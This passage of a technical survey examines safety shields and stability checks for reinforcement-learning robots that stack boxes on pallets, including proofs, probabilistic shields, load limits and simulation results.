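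Let *x* be the stack, with the position, weight and load limit of every box. The opponent picks a box *b* from the catalog *B*, and the robot picks a move *a*, which is either a placement or a fallback. *F(x, b, a)* is the set of all stacks that the model considers possible afterwards, including those where the box lands slightly off target. *G* is the set of acceptable stacks, for instance those in which nothing has collapsed and no box carries more than its limit. The winning region *W* is the largest subset of *G* for which

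$$\forall x \in W,\ \forall b \in B,\ \exists a:\quad F(x,b,a) \subseteq W$$

and the shield's mask has a one wherever *F(x, b, a)* lies inside *W*. An ordinary feasibility check tests something weaker, namely whether the next stack is acceptable, which means that *F(x, b, a)* lies inside *G*. The two masks are certain to agree only if *W* and *G* are the same set.

Computing *W* by brute force is infeasible. Even the small pallet in the worked example, with 100 cells and heights from 0 to 10, has 11^100 possible height maps, or about 10^104, not counting the weights. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states. A shield for palletizing therefore needs an argument that makes an exhaustive search unnecessary.

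### When checking one step ahead is enough

The argument is an induction with four conditions:

1. The empty pallet is acceptable.
2. Every placement that the check admits turns an acceptable stack into another acceptable stack, whichever of the modeled outcomes occurs.
3. For every box, the robot has a fallback that leaves the stack as it is, such as setting the box aside.
4. The stack doesn't change between moves.

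The pallet starts out acceptable. Each move is either an admitted placement or a fallback, and both keep an acceptable pallet acceptable, so it stays acceptable for any number of boxes in any order. Since a fallback is always available, every acceptable stack belongs to the winning region. Therefore *W* equals *G*, and a veto that looks one step ahead is a complete shield.

Most of the difficulty is in condition 2. It concerns the whole stack, so testing the support under the new box isn't enough, and the check has to call a physics test that covers every box. Condition 2 still holds if that test rejects some placements that would have been stable, but this wastes some space.

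Condition 3 is easier to meet in palletizing than in many other uses of shields. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff, whereas a robot arm can usually put the box down and wait. But a fallback must always be available. Once the buffer is full, the program needs another fallback, and the last resort has to be calling a person, in case a box fits on no pallet. Rearranging the stack does not satisfy condition 3, because each removal changes the stack and needs a separate check.

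### Where one step is too short

In the strict online packing that Zhao and colleagues studied, the robot must place each box as soon as it arrives. If the supply of boxes is endless, the opponent always wins this game, because every box takes up space and the pallet has a height limit, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirements in such cases, but on a pallet that would mean accepting weak support, so adding a fallback is clearly better.

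A finite order can be winnable without an unlimited fallback, but the shield then has to look ahead. Suppose a pallet is four cells long and one cell wide, and every box needs support under its whole base. The order has two short boxes, each two cells long, and one long box of four cells, all equally high. They arrive in an unknown sequence, the buffer holds one box, and there is no second pallet. A short box comes first and goes to the left end. The long box comes next, fits nowhere and goes into the buffer. When the other short box arrives, a one-step check allows it on top of the first because its whole base is supported there. If it goes there, the long box can never be placed. A shield that looks ahead would allow only the right end, which makes a level surface for the long box. With a second pallet, the same mistake would waste space without breaking any rule.

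Creep, the slow deformation of cardboard under a constant load, breaks condition 4. The stack keeps deforming while the robot sets a box aside, and waiting for a person may take much longer. As with the water tank, whose level changes while the valve stays still, the remedy is a margin. Engineers can set the longest time a load may stand and check each placement against what a carton can carry for that long. This restricts the acceptable set to stacks that can stand for that time, and the one-step veto works again within it. The storage-time factor in the packaging industry's load formula does roughly this, provided the pallet leaves on time. It does not account for a box that slowly tilts because the two cartons beneath it shorten by different amounts.

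Some rules concern the finished pallet. Suppose the center of mass must end up within 10 centimeters of the middle, measured along the pallet's length, and the robot puts a 20-kilogram box 40 centimeters to the left. The robot must then place at least 12 kilograms at the same distance on the right before it may close the pallet. If the order can end at any time, the first placement is already unsafe, because the order might end before the robot restores the balance. Requiring balance after every box would be safe, but it would forbid placing the first box outside the central 20 centimeters. A program that knows which boxes remain, but not their sequence, can allow the placement if those boxes can restore the balance whatever their sequence and will have support on the right-hand side.

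Like balance, interlocking depends on later boxes. Both rules are still safety properties because a violation happens at a definite moment, when an unbalanced or poorly interlocked pallet is closed, so the theorem still applies. Only the one-step shortcut fails, because closing the pallet early, normally a harmless fallback, can now break either rule.

A compromise is to look a few steps ahead. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) let the shield use the time between two decisions to compute the risk of each upcoming action over the next *k* steps. With five types of box and about 28 allowed placements for each, looking three boxes ahead means checking roughly 2.7 million sequences, which may be manageable if each check is quick. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The agent can still reach a state where every action is risky,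 if the danger lies more than *k* steps ahead. The computation is also not guaranteed to finish in time, so the agent needs an alternative such as waiting, which a palletizing robot can normally do.

### The policy drops out of the proof

The proof of the theorem depends on the starting state, the winning region and the model, but not on how the policy was trained. A policy trained in a crude simulator, or one that chooses actions at random, therefore gets the same guarantee as an excellent one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to the sim-to-real gap. A trained policy may violate safety rules on a real robot because reality differs from the simulator, and the shield then substitutes an action from a fallback controller with its own proof of safety. Their experiments used grid worlds, so this claim is supported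 by the proof rather than by hardware trials.

For palletizing, this means a badly trained policy can waste space and fill the buffer, but it can't make the stack unsafe as long as the shield's model is right. The weak point is that model, which includes the weights, load limits, height map and accuracy of the arm.

An obvious objection is that shielding only shifts engineers' worry from whether the simulator matches the warehouse to whether the shield's model does. The theorem does not establish that the model is accurate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists a reliable world model among the open challenges and notes that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

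The usual argument for relying on a small model is that it is easier to test than a network. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, note that building a shield usually takes fewer resources than verifying the whole system, because the model covers only the safety aspects and the learned controller can remain a black box. For a pallet, the model is mostly a list of quantities with tolerances. An engineer can weigh the boxes, crush some cartons and measure how far from the target the arm releases a box. If the largest error in the tests is 6 millimeters, the model can allow for 10. A network that performed well on 10,000 stacks provides no such list, and nobody can say which feature of the next stack might make it fail.

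This reply is convincing only for the quantities in the model, because those are the only ones the measurements cover. If the model leaves out friction, weighing cartons will not reveal that glossy ones slide.

When the model is slightly wrong, safety again depends on the policy. Training that rewards only density favors tight placements, some of which pass the check so narrowly that a small error in the model would change the result. Testing the check on random placements could therefore underestimate how often it fails in use. Könighofer and colleagues saw a related effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one.

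A running system can at least watch for violations of the model. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, add a program that checks each event against the shield's assumptions and pauses the agent when an assumption fails. A palletizing cell could similarly compare the camera's height map with the predicted one after every placement. This would catch a crooked box before the next one goes on top. It would not prevent a sudden collapse, because nothing would reveal the error before the collapse.

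### Deadlock and over-blocking

A shield deadlocks when it permits no action. The theorem rules this out for a shield computed from the complete specification, but engineers often write the vetoes separately. Corsi and colleagues show that two shields that never deadlock on their own may deadlock together. On a pallet, the support check might admit only positions on the left for the next box, while the load check admits only positions on the right. Corsi and colleagues' algorithm keeps the actions that both shields permit, then removes, one step at a time, every state that leads to a deadlock. This removal is unnecessary if both vetoes always accept the same neutral fallback, because no deadlock can then arise.

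A robot can remain safe without ever completing its task. For example, a check that refuses every box keeps the stack stable. Jin and colleagues warn that a shielded robot can get stuck. In palletizing, the robot could enter a loop in which a deterministic policy proposes a forbidden position, the check refuses it, and the policy proposes the same position again because neither the stack nor the box has changed. A mask over forbidden positions or a ranked list of options prevents this loop.

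Over-blocking is harder to fix because it comes from the same conservative assumptions that make the model safe. Corsi and colleagues' method divides continuous positions into grid cells and assumes the worst within each cell, so it can fail to find a safe controller even when one exists. A finer grid helps but takes longer to compute. In palletizing, a wider tolerance can only remove placements from the mask, and if the mask is often empty, the buffer fills up and pallets are left half-empty.

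A rule that every box must eventually reach a pallet is a liveness property, meaning that something good must happen at some point. No finite record can prove a violation, so it is hard to say when a shield should step in. Two shields from 2025 handle this in different ways. In one, *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) enforce progress on a trained policy by raising the probability of actions that lead toward the goal. A parameter sets how strongly the shield interferes, and an operator can change it during the run. They tested the shield on a simulated robot in a grid-shaped factory. A warehouse could perhaps raise such a parameter as the buffer fills, to make the robot more likely to close the pallet.

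Georgescu and colleagues' shield keeps progress possible but does not force it. When an assumption fails, a program first weakens the specification's assumptions and then, if no shield exists for the result, its guarantees. That is reasonable for the computer game in their tests, but in palletizing the software could relax a load limit to keep the line moving. A designer would have to exclude the physical rules from these changes.

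A deadline would be enough for many warehouses. A rule such as "no box waits in the buffer for more than 20 placements" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, so an ordinary shield can enforce it by closing the pallet in time.

### Probabilistic shields

An absolute shield needs a model in which the robot can rule out every bad outcome. If any carton in the model may be weaker than its labeled strength, nearly every placement could lead to a collapse, so the shield forbids nearly all of them. A probabilistic shield instead allows placements with a small risk of collapse.

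The simplest design blocks each placement whose own risk exceeds a threshold, but small risks add up. If every placement carries an independent 1 percent risk of collapse, a pallet of 40 boxes has a 33 percent risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of shield, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, guarantees no bound on the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues also use a relative threshold. It avoids deadlock because it always allows the safest action, but it would do so even if that action were very likely to bring down the stack.

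Heck and colleagues also prove that when the risk limit is above zero, no shield can guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit and also leave every safe policy untouched. In a palletizing version of their counterexample, the next box is equally likely to be heavy or light, and the risk limit is 50 percent. For each kind of box, the robot has one safe placement and one that certainly topples the stack. A policy that chooses the bad placement only for heavy boxes stays within the limit, as does one that chooses it only for light boxes, but a policy that chooses it for both always fails. When a heavy box arrives, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done with a light one, so it must either block an acceptable policy or risk admitting an unacceptable one. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because both bad placements are then forbidden.

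Heck and colleagues compare several ways of dealing with this:

| Shield | When it permits a risky action | Does the limit on total risk hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold | The action is not much riskier than the safest one | No |
| Optimistic | The extra risk taken so far is within the limit, assuming the safest behavior in all other cases | No |
| Pessimistic | The total would stay within the limit even with the worst behavior in all other cases | Yes, but in tests it permitted no more than an absolute shield |
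| Saturated | Permitting any further policy would break the limit | Yes, but no general algorithm computes it; shields built up from recorded runs approach it |

A shield can also limit total risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each state a remaining allowance of risk and proves that the total stays within the limit, provided the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. In warehouses, designers rarely know them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities from samples, puts a range around each estimate and assumes the worst value in the range. The limit then holds with a stated confidence. In the paper's experiments, shields that relied on a single best estimate could violate the limit.

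The difference matters a lot for rare events like collapses. If 300 test placements all hold, the estimated risk per placement is zero, but at 95 percent confidence the true risk could still be as high as 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the risk for a 40-box pallet is below 1 percent, an engineer would need about 12,000 test placements in a row without a collapse, assuming that every placement carries the same independent risk. If the model distinguishes several kinds of placement, each kind needs its own tests.

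*ProSh* (2025) avoids needing a model by training a second network, the backup critic, to estimate risk. Its guarantee depends on how accurate that critic is, so the system's safety again relies on a neural network.

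## Proofs that a stack stands

A one-step veto needs a test of the whole stack, which a support ratio can't provide. One such test from mechanics is to write down the forces on every box and check whether they can balance.

### The conditions for balance

Wang and Hauser (2018), in *Stable bin packing of non-convex 3D objects with a robot manipulator*, call a pile stable when every object in it is in static equilibrium, meaning that the forces on it cancel and so do their turning effects. They reduce each touching surface to a set of contact points. At contact *k*, one object exerts a force *f*k on the other, which pushes back equally hard. In slightly more compact notation than theirs, the following must hold for every box *i* and every contact *k*:

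$$\sum_k \sigma_{ik} f_k + m_i g = 0, \qquad \sum_k \sigma_{ik}\,(p_k - c_i)\times f_k = 0$$

$$f_k \cdot n_k \ge 0, \qquad \|f_k^{\perp}\| \le \mu_k\,(f_k \cdot n_k)$$

Here *m*i is the mass of box *i*, *c*i is its center of mass and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. Contact *k* lies at *p*k, *n*k is the direction perpendicular to the surface there, *f*k⊥ is the part of the contact force along the surface, and μk is the coefficient of friction. The sign σ is 1 if the force acts on box *i*, −1 if its reaction does, and 0 if box *i* is not part of the contact. The upper line balances forces and torques. In the lower line, the first condition means that contacts can push but not pull. The second is the friction limit, because the surfaces slide if the sideways force exceeds μk times the push.

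A program gives the conditions to a linear-programming solver as linear equations and inequalities, and the solver either finds forces that satisfy them or establishes that none exist. To locate the contact points, Wang and Hauser's program enlarges the shapes slightly and finds where they overlap. It then merges points that lie within the same centimeter or so, which keeps the problem small but makes the edge of a support imprecise by several millimeters. Friction limits the permitted forces to a cone, which isn't linear, so the program replaces the cone with a pyramid. A pyramid that fits inside the cone errs on the safe side by excluding some permitted forces. According to *Robustness Assessment of Assemblies in Frictional Contact* (Nadeau and Kelly, 2024), a pyramid with a square base keeps about 65 percent of the permitted sideways forces, and one with an octagonal base keeps about 90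 percent.

If the solver finds no solution, the program treats the arrangement as unstable. Wang and Hauser require this test for every intermediate pile as well as the finished one, and a shield needs the same.

### Balancing forces that may never arise

A failed test is conclusive, because a stack has to move if no possible set of forces can balance it. A passed test is weaker evidence, because there are usually many solutions and the real boxes produce only one. For example, three boxes in a column have three touching surfaces. With four corner points per surface and three force components per point, there are 36 unknowns but only 18 equations for the three boxes.

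*Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (Haas-Heger, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem using the example of a robot hand that touches an object on both sides. A solver will find friction forces at the fingers that could hold the object against an upward push. But those forces exist only if the fingers were already squeezing the object, and otherwise it slips out.

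A stack on a pallet can also meet the conditions and still fall. Suppose a 10-kilogram box has nothing under it and is in a slot exactly its own width between two heavy columns. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the conditions hold if each column presses on the box with 98 newtons, because friction can then carry half the weight on each side. But nothing makes the columns press, so the box drops. No planner would propose this placement, but wherever boxes touch side by side, the solver can accept a weak placement by assuming a sideways force that isn't there.

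A fast, exact stability test that works for every stack is unlikely to exist. *Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021) recounts Palmer's result that deciding whether an arrangement of rigid polygonal bodies is stable is co-NP complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A linear program can test a weaker property, which Palmer called "potential stability". A stack must have this property to stand, but a stack that has it may still fall.

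Nadeau and Kelly get a single answer by dropping the assumption that objects are perfectly rigid. They treat each contact point as a stiff spring and choose the forces that store the least energy, which are the ones with the smallest sum of squares. The result is only as good as the spring assumption. They also cite a finding that a nearly rigid object deforms by much less than the uncertainty about its shape, so the exact contact points in a stack of cartons are unknown.

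For boxes with level faces, a simpler solution is to exclude friction from the solver's calculation. Haas-Heger and colleagues report a proof by Pang and others that if a held object can balance a load without friction, it also stays still with friction, whatever the coefficient. The same reasoning applies to a stack. If vertical contact forces alone can balance every box, no movement that the contacts allow releases energy as it begins, and friction can only absorb energy, so nothing sets the boxes moving. Without friction, the box in the slot has no support, so the test rejects it. Excluding friction would rule out most useful grasps in a robot hand, but it limits palletizing little because the weight of a box on a level surface acts straight down.

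A practical check needs a margin, because a stack exactly on the point of tipping still passes and because the input can contain errors. *Standing on a common ground* (Mazur, Gamer and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for judging the stability of air-cargo pallets against an independent physics simulation. All the methods produced errors. Simulating the stack was the most accurate, and Mazur and colleagues recommend equilibrium calculations as a good compromise between accuracy and running time.

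### Three boxes that pass one at a time

An example with three boxes shows the weakness of checking only the new box. Seen from the side, box A stands on the pallet from 0 to 4. Box B lies on A from 0 to 6, so its last third is unsupported. Box C stands on B from 4 to 6, directly above the overhang. All three boxes are equally deep, and each has its center of mass in the middle.

Box B rests on box A with 67 percent support, and its center, at 3, is above A. Box C rests on B with 100 percent support. GOPT's support test accepts both placements, but B can pivot on A's edge at 4. B's weight acts 1 unit to the left of that edge and C's weight acts 1 unit to the right, so B tips whenever C is heavier than B.

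The load doesn't have to be directly on the overhang's tip for this to matter, and the weight needed depends strongly on how much of B is supported. If *s* is the supported share of B and C covers the whole overhang, B tips when

$$\frac{m_C}{m_B} > \frac{2s-1}{1-s}$$

| Support under B | B tips if C weighs more than | Reason for choosing this value |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 times B | Just passes GOPT's area test |
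| 67% | 1 times B | The example |
| 70% | 1.33 times B | The industry guideline |
| 95% | 18 times B | The limit in the 2020 rule of Zhao and colleagues when two corners hang free |

At 51 percent support, less than half a kilogram on the overhang topples a 10-kilogram box. The industry guideline would reject box B in the example, but it accepts a box with 70 percent support, which a moderately heavier box can still tip. At 95 percent, the danger is mostly theoretical, because if all boxes had the same density, C would have to be 360 times as tall as B to tip it. A strict support ratio therefore protects the boxes below indirectly, by leaving very little overhang to place a box on, but it also rejects sound placements. To do better, a program has to account for what happens under B when C is placed on it.

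### Passing known weights down the stack

In *Learning Practically Feasible Policies for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2021) check whether a stack is stable using a data structure called the adaptive stacking tree. The new box is at the root, the boxes it rests on are the next level, and so on down to the floor. The program follows the weight along the branches and checks at each box whether the combined center of mass of that box and everything it carries is still supported.

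If a box rests on a single other box, all its weight passes to that one, and the two share a center of mass:

$$c = \frac{m_B\,c_B + m_C\,c_C}{m_B + m_C}$$

In the example, suppose B weighs 10 kilograms and C weighs 12. Their combined center of mass is at (10 × 3 + 12 × 5)/22, or 4.09, which is past the edge of A, so the program rejects C. If C weighs 8 kilograms instead, the center is at 3.89 and the program accepts C.

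When a box rests on two others, the program uses the law of the lever to split its weight between them. With three or more supports, it writes a lever equation for each pair, adds one further constraint and finds the least-squares solution. Four supports, for example, give seven equations for four unknown forces. Because the equations can't all hold, the solution may not balance the box exactly, so with three or more supports the tree gives a good estimate but not a proof.

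Only boxes that carry some of the new weight need an update. Zhao and colleagues put the work at *N* log *N* for *N* boxes, compared with *N*² when the program revisits the whole stack. They compared the tree with simpler checks, taking the Bullet physics simulator as the reference:

| Check | Stability | Space utilization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support rule from 2020 | 100% | 58.3% | 0.18 ms |
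| Center of the new box only | 93.7% | 66.3% | 0.38 ms |
| Stacking tree | 99.9% | 71.3% | 0.50 ms |
| Bullet simulator | reference | – | 58 ms |

Checking only the center of the new box, which fails in the three-box example, was wrong too often to be useful as a veto. The old support rule never failed, but it reduced space utilization by 13 percentage points. Packing stopped at the first unstable placement, so some of the lower utilization in the second row comes from stacks that ended early.

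If the tree's 99.9 percent figure means one wrong approval in a thousand placements, a pallet of 40 boxes has about a 4 percent chance of containing at least one wrongly approved box. Zhao and colleagues chose the tree for its speed during training and suggest running a slower, more accurate check alongside it in practice.

The larger difficulty is that the tree requires the weight of every box and assumes each box's weight is evenly distributed. If a 12-kilogram box is labeled as 8 kilograms, the program will approve C.

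Known weights also permit stacks that depend on a counterweight. Suppose a 10-kilogram box K stands on the left end of B, from 0 to 2, and C weighs 15 kilograms. The shared center is at 3.29, well within the support. If the robot removes K to rearrange the pallet, the center moves to 4.2 and B tips, even though nothing was resting on K. A program that uses the tree therefore has to check removals as carefully as placements.

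### Regions that can bear any weight

Gao and colleagues avoid weights altogether. Their method records, for the top of every box, the region where a later box may press down as hard as it likes without tipping anything. They call it a load-bearable convex polygon. A new box may count on support only inside these regions, so its support polygon is the smallest convex shape around the parts of its base that lie on them:

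$$P_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{CH}\Big(\bigcup_{j:\,h_j = z_{\text{new}}} F_{\text{new}} \cap P_j\Big)$$

*F*new is the base of the new box, and *z*new is the height of its underside. *P*j is the bearable region on top of box *j*, at height *h*j, and CH is the convex hull. The pallet floor counts as one bearable region at height zero.

The box's center of mass also has to be inside this polygon. Its exact position is unknown, but Gao and colleagues assume that its offset from the geometric center along each dimension is at most a fixed fraction δ of that dimension. For a base of 60 by 40 centimeters and a δ of 10 percent, the center of mass could be above any point in a rectangle of 12 by 8 centimeters. Its height doesn't affect the test, and because the polygon is convex, the program needs to test only the corners of that rectangle.

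For a box that overhangs a straight edge, a δ of 20 percent gives exactly the 70 percent support in the industry guideline, provided the whole supported part lies on bearable regions.

The proof has four parts:

1. Lemma: if a box stands stably on the floor, its whole top face is bearable, since a load at any point of the top goes straight down into the floor.
2. Theorem: a support polygon computed from bearable regions is itself bearable. Once the new box is in place, the same polygon, moved up to the top of that box, joins the list.
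3. First corollary: if the center of mass of the new box lies in its support polygon, the box is stable.
4. Second corollary: the boxes underneath stay stable too, so the program never has to recheck them.

In their printed argument for the theorem, Gao and colleagues note that the hull is convex, but convexity alone doesn't show that the hull can bear a load. The companion paper *Stability Ensured Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Bin Packing* (Gao and Chong, 2025) supplies the missing step. Two parallel upward forces add up to one force acting between them, and changing their proportions can place it anywhere on the line that joins them. Conversely, a weight at any point of the hull splits into pushes on the bearable regions at its corners. For example, a load three quarters of the way from one support to another puts three quarters of its weight on the nearer one.

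Each of those pushes lands on a region that can bear any weight, where it splits again, and so on down to the floor. Doing this for every box and adding up the results gives a complete set of forces that balances the stack. These forces are all vertical pushes, so they need no friction. The existence of a balancing set of forces that needs no friction is enough to prove that the stack stands, so the proof avoids the problem of forces that never arise.

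In the three-box example, B's support polygon runs from 0 to 4. B's center of mass is inside it for any δ up to about 17 percent, so the check accepts B and marks only the part of its top from 0 to 4 as able to bear load. C would stand from 4 to 6, with its center at 5, and would touch that region along a line at most, so the check rejects C regardless of its weight. C could stand from 2 to 4, directly above A.

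The method also rejects C when C is lighter than B and would have stood, because a program without the weights can't distinguish these cases. In return, no accepted box depends on a counterweight. The bearable region on a box depends only on what is beneath it, so removing a box that carries nothing leaves every other region unchanged. The tree's problem with box K therefore can't occur, and a robot rearranging the stack needs no separate balance calculation before it lifts a box off the top.

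A stack is acceptable here if every box in it has its center of mass inside its support polygon. The second corollary gives the shielding argument the result it needs, which is that each admitted placement keeps an acceptable stack acceptable, for any weights and any later sequence of boxes. If the fallback leaves the stack alone and the boxes keep their shape, the one-step veto is therefore a complete shield against tipping.

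This check is also fast. Alongside the height map, the program keeps a feasibility map, a grid that marks each cell true or false depending on whether the surface there can bear a load. The program then finds the support polygon in one pass over the cells under the new box. Gao and colleagues timed this method on 1,000 sequences of 500 boxes and found it at least five times faster than the stacking tree. Its time per check hardly changed as the stack grew, while the tree slowed down, most of all when every box was 12 centimeters high and each rested on many others.

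Gao and Chong trained GOPT with the new check as a mask and reached 73.6 percent space utilization, modestly below the 76.1 percent of the original GOPT, whose test would have accepted C.

### Side forces and soft boxes

Gao and Chong explicitly assume that every item is a rigid cuboid and that no sideways forces act between items. They write that, under these assumptions, any point in a bearable region can take an infinite force.

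The assumption about sideways forces is milder than it looks while the stack is at rest, because a neighbor touching a balanced box can only block its movement. But the proof accounts only for gravity, so it no longer applies if there is a push from outside, such as when the gripper brushes a box or a forklift brakes.

Nadeau and Kelly's method covers such pushes. It computes the greatest force that an assembly can withstand at a given point and in a given direction, checking separately for sliding and toppling. For example, take a single 20-kilogram box, 30 centimeters wide and 60 tall, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. A horizontal push at the top edge would need 78 newtons to slide the box but only 49 to topple it, so the limit is 49. The polygon check gives this box its highest score because its whole base is supported. The calculation takes longer for larger stacks, though usually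 under a second, and it requires the exact shapes, weights and friction coefficients that Gao and colleagues tried to do without.

Rigidity is the more serious assumption for cardboard. The cartons that Dunno and Ge crushed had shortened by nearly 10 millimeters when they failed. If a load rests on two cartons whose centers are 40 centimeters apart, and one sinks 10 millimeters and the other doesn't, the load tilts by about 1.4 degrees. This is trivial for a single low box, but the top of a 1.5-meter column would move sideways by almost 4 centimeters, and its center of mass by half as much. The margin for an uncertain center of mass might absorb that shift, but the proof doesn't show that it will, because it assumes the boxes are rigid.

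The polygon check does not account for crushing. It would let a robot pile 15-kilogram boxes up to the height limit on a carton that may carry only 30 kilograms, because the whole top of the carton counts as "bearable", which in this check means strong enough for any load.

### What a joint proof would need

*One4Many-StablePacker* (2025) describes a packing policy that enforces a stability rule and a load rule together. The center of each item's base must lie inside the hull of its supports, and the load on each item must stay within its capacity. In a case study with seven item types, the policy filled 84.24 percent of the space with neither rule, 83.36 percent with only the stability rule, 82.49 percent with only the load rule, and 80.80 percent with both. Without the load rule, it put heavy items on top of lighter ones.

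Passing both rules doesn't prove that a stack will stand, however. Suppose B weighs 10 kilograms and has a load limit of 15 kilograms, and C weighs 12 kilograms. C's center is over B and its weight is within B's limit, so both rules as stated allow C to be placed on B, even though B then tips.

Replacing the support rule with bearable polygons closes that gap. The remaining step is to bound the loads, so the program can no longer ignore weights, which was a convenience of the polygon method. It needs an upper limit on the weight of every box and a lower limit on the strength of every carton.

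Many sets of forces can balance the same stack. Finding one is enough to check for tipping but not for crushing, because the real forces may differ from the set that the program found. In the earlier example of two cartons under a 30-kilogram box, the weaker carton could carry 10 kilograms, and the balanced arrangements put anything from 0 to 17.1 kilograms on it. Nadeau and Kelly's least-squares rule, applied only to the contacts under that box, gives 11.8 kilograms. A solver that may choose the forces would pick an arrangement that puts less than 10 kilograms on the weaker carton and report the stack as safe.

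A strength limit is easy to add to the solver's conditions, but it doesn't prove that a stack will stand. *StableLego* (2024), a method for analyzing toy-brick structures, includes such a limit by treating a structure as stable if no friction force between the bricks exceeds what they can hold. In a steel frame, an overloaded part often yields and passes the excess load to its neighbors while still carrying its own share. A carton wall weakens when it buckles, so it can't keep carrying its share.

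A sound check would demand that no balanced arrangement overload any box:

$$\max_{f \in E} L_j(f) \le b_j \quad \text{for every box } j$$

*E* is the set of all vertical forces that balance the stack, *L*j is the load they put on box *j*, and *b*j is that box's limit. Each maximum is one linear program. If the stack has passed the polygon check, the program can safely use the greatest possible weight for each box, because the contact forces can always transmit extra weight to the floor, so adding weight can't reduce the worst case. The same calculation can include the uncertain centers of mass as extra unknowns.

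The program would have to solve this for the whole stack, because taking the worst case at each level and passing it down counts the same weight more than once. In the two-carton example, the worst cases are 30 kilograms on one carton and 17.1 on the other. They add up to 47.1 kilograms, though the weight is only 30, and the excess would grow with every layer.

Even the global version lacks the property that made the polygon method fast. A new box can raise the load on anything beneath it, so the second corollary has no counterpart for crushing, and checking a proposed placement may require solving dozens of linear programs. That would be more practical for the one placement the policy has chosen than for every cell of the mask. The result would also be no more reliable than the strength limits.

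### From the proof to the program

A stability theorem about support polygons applies to a pallet only if the software computes those polygons. After each placement, the software must update the feasibility map by marking cells inside the new support polygon as true and cells where the new box overhangs that polygon as false.

The update algorithm that Gao and colleagues print does only the first. It copies the old map and sets every cell of the new polygon to true. No line sets a cell to false. With cells one unit wide, the three-box example runs as follows:

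| Step | Cells 4 and 5, as printed | Cells 4 and 5, by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Empty pallet | true | true, bare floor |
| A placed on cells 0 to 3 | true | true, bare floor |
| B placed on cells 0 to 5 | true | false, overhang |
| C proposed for cells 4 and 5 | accept | reject |

The map must start as true everywhere, or the check would reject the first box. Cells 4 and 5 therefore still hold the initial "true", which described the floor, while the height map already shows the top of B. The check combines the two maps and finds that C has a fully supported base with its center in the middle, so the program as printed would accept a placement that the method was designed to exclude.

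This may well be an omission only in the printed algorithm. Gao and colleagues' robot also unpacks boxes, and they write that the program deletes the corresponding region when the robot removes a box. The printed algorithm can't do that either, so the software used in their experiments must contain more than was printed. In July 2025 the paper's public record listed a single version and no correction, and there seems to be no released code that would settle the question. Gao and Chong describe the new region correctly but print no update algorithm.

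The one-line repair is to set all cells under the new box to false, then set those in the new polygon to true. Someone who copies the listing may also need to change how it finds the level of support. It takes the minimum of the height map, which is right for Gao and colleagues because their map records the distance down from a ceiling camera. On a map that records the height of the stack, the minimum would be the lowest point under the box instead of the highest.

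Either mistake could go unnoticed in the published measurements. Gao and colleagues measure only how fast the check runs, because they argue that any placement their method approves is stable and cite a loading trial on a real robot. But the argument covers the theorem, and a timing test would give much the same result with a faulty map. The error would also stay hidden in most stacks, since it does harm only when a box heavy enough to tip what is below lands on an overhang.

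The three boxes, with C heavier than B, make a good first test for any such program. A broader test has the program build thousands of random stacks, assigns the boxes random weights within the stated bounds, and runs a separate equilibrium solver without friction on every intermediate stack. By the theorem, the solver should find balancing forces every time, so a single failure points to a fault in one of the two programs.

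## Simulation experiments: do checked placements hold?

A separate equilibrium solver can confirm that a program matches the theory behind it, but the solver and the program both assume rigid boxes. Physics simulators can add soft boxes, impacts and a robot arm, so they are an easy way to count how often a placement passes a check and then fails. The earliest experiments with checks in packing instead used them to help the network learn.

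### Checks inside the training loop

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues measured how much a check helps by training their policy without its mask and without the extra training terms that steer it toward allowed cells. This version filled 7.8 percent of the container on average, compared with 66.9 percent for the full one. That is less than the volume of the largest possible box, which could fill an eighth of the container because each side was limited to half the container's matching dimension. Each attempt ended at the first failure, so the unmasked policy rarely reached a half-full container and could hardly learn to pack one.

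The mask was far less reliable as a safety device. With it, 99.5 percent of placements were legal, so if errors were independent, a pallet of 40 boxes would have an 18 percent chance of at least one illegal placement. "Legal" also meant only that the placement satisfied the support rule.

Later researchers instead trained masks on simulated physical outcomes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Task Planners for Robotic Palletization* (2024) did this in rounds. A policy that relied on handwritten rules produced the first data, and a network trained on that data then served as the mask for further training. One round was not enough because a new policy builds stacks unlike those the network has learned from.

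Zhang and colleagues dropped this first stage in 2025 and trained the mask and the policy together. Each order had 40 boxes, half of them light and soft, the other half hard and ten times as dense. The simulated placements that trained the mask included small random shifts and turns to imitate an imprecise robot. The program always kept the stacks that had just collapsed but only a tenth of the others, so the network learned mostly from its own mistakes. In their tests, the learned mask did much better than a rule about support:

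| Mask | Space utilization | Boxes placed, on average | Runs that ended in instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 12.3 | 100% |
| Support rule | 26% | 15.9 | 95% |
| Learned | 68% | 39.4 | 1% |

The support rule was barely better than no mask because it ignores whether the box below is soft. Another handwritten rule, like the "fragile" labels in older planning software, could keep hard boxes off soft ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a handwritten rule for density and stiffness would be cumbersome and not generalize, but they did not compare their network with such a rule.

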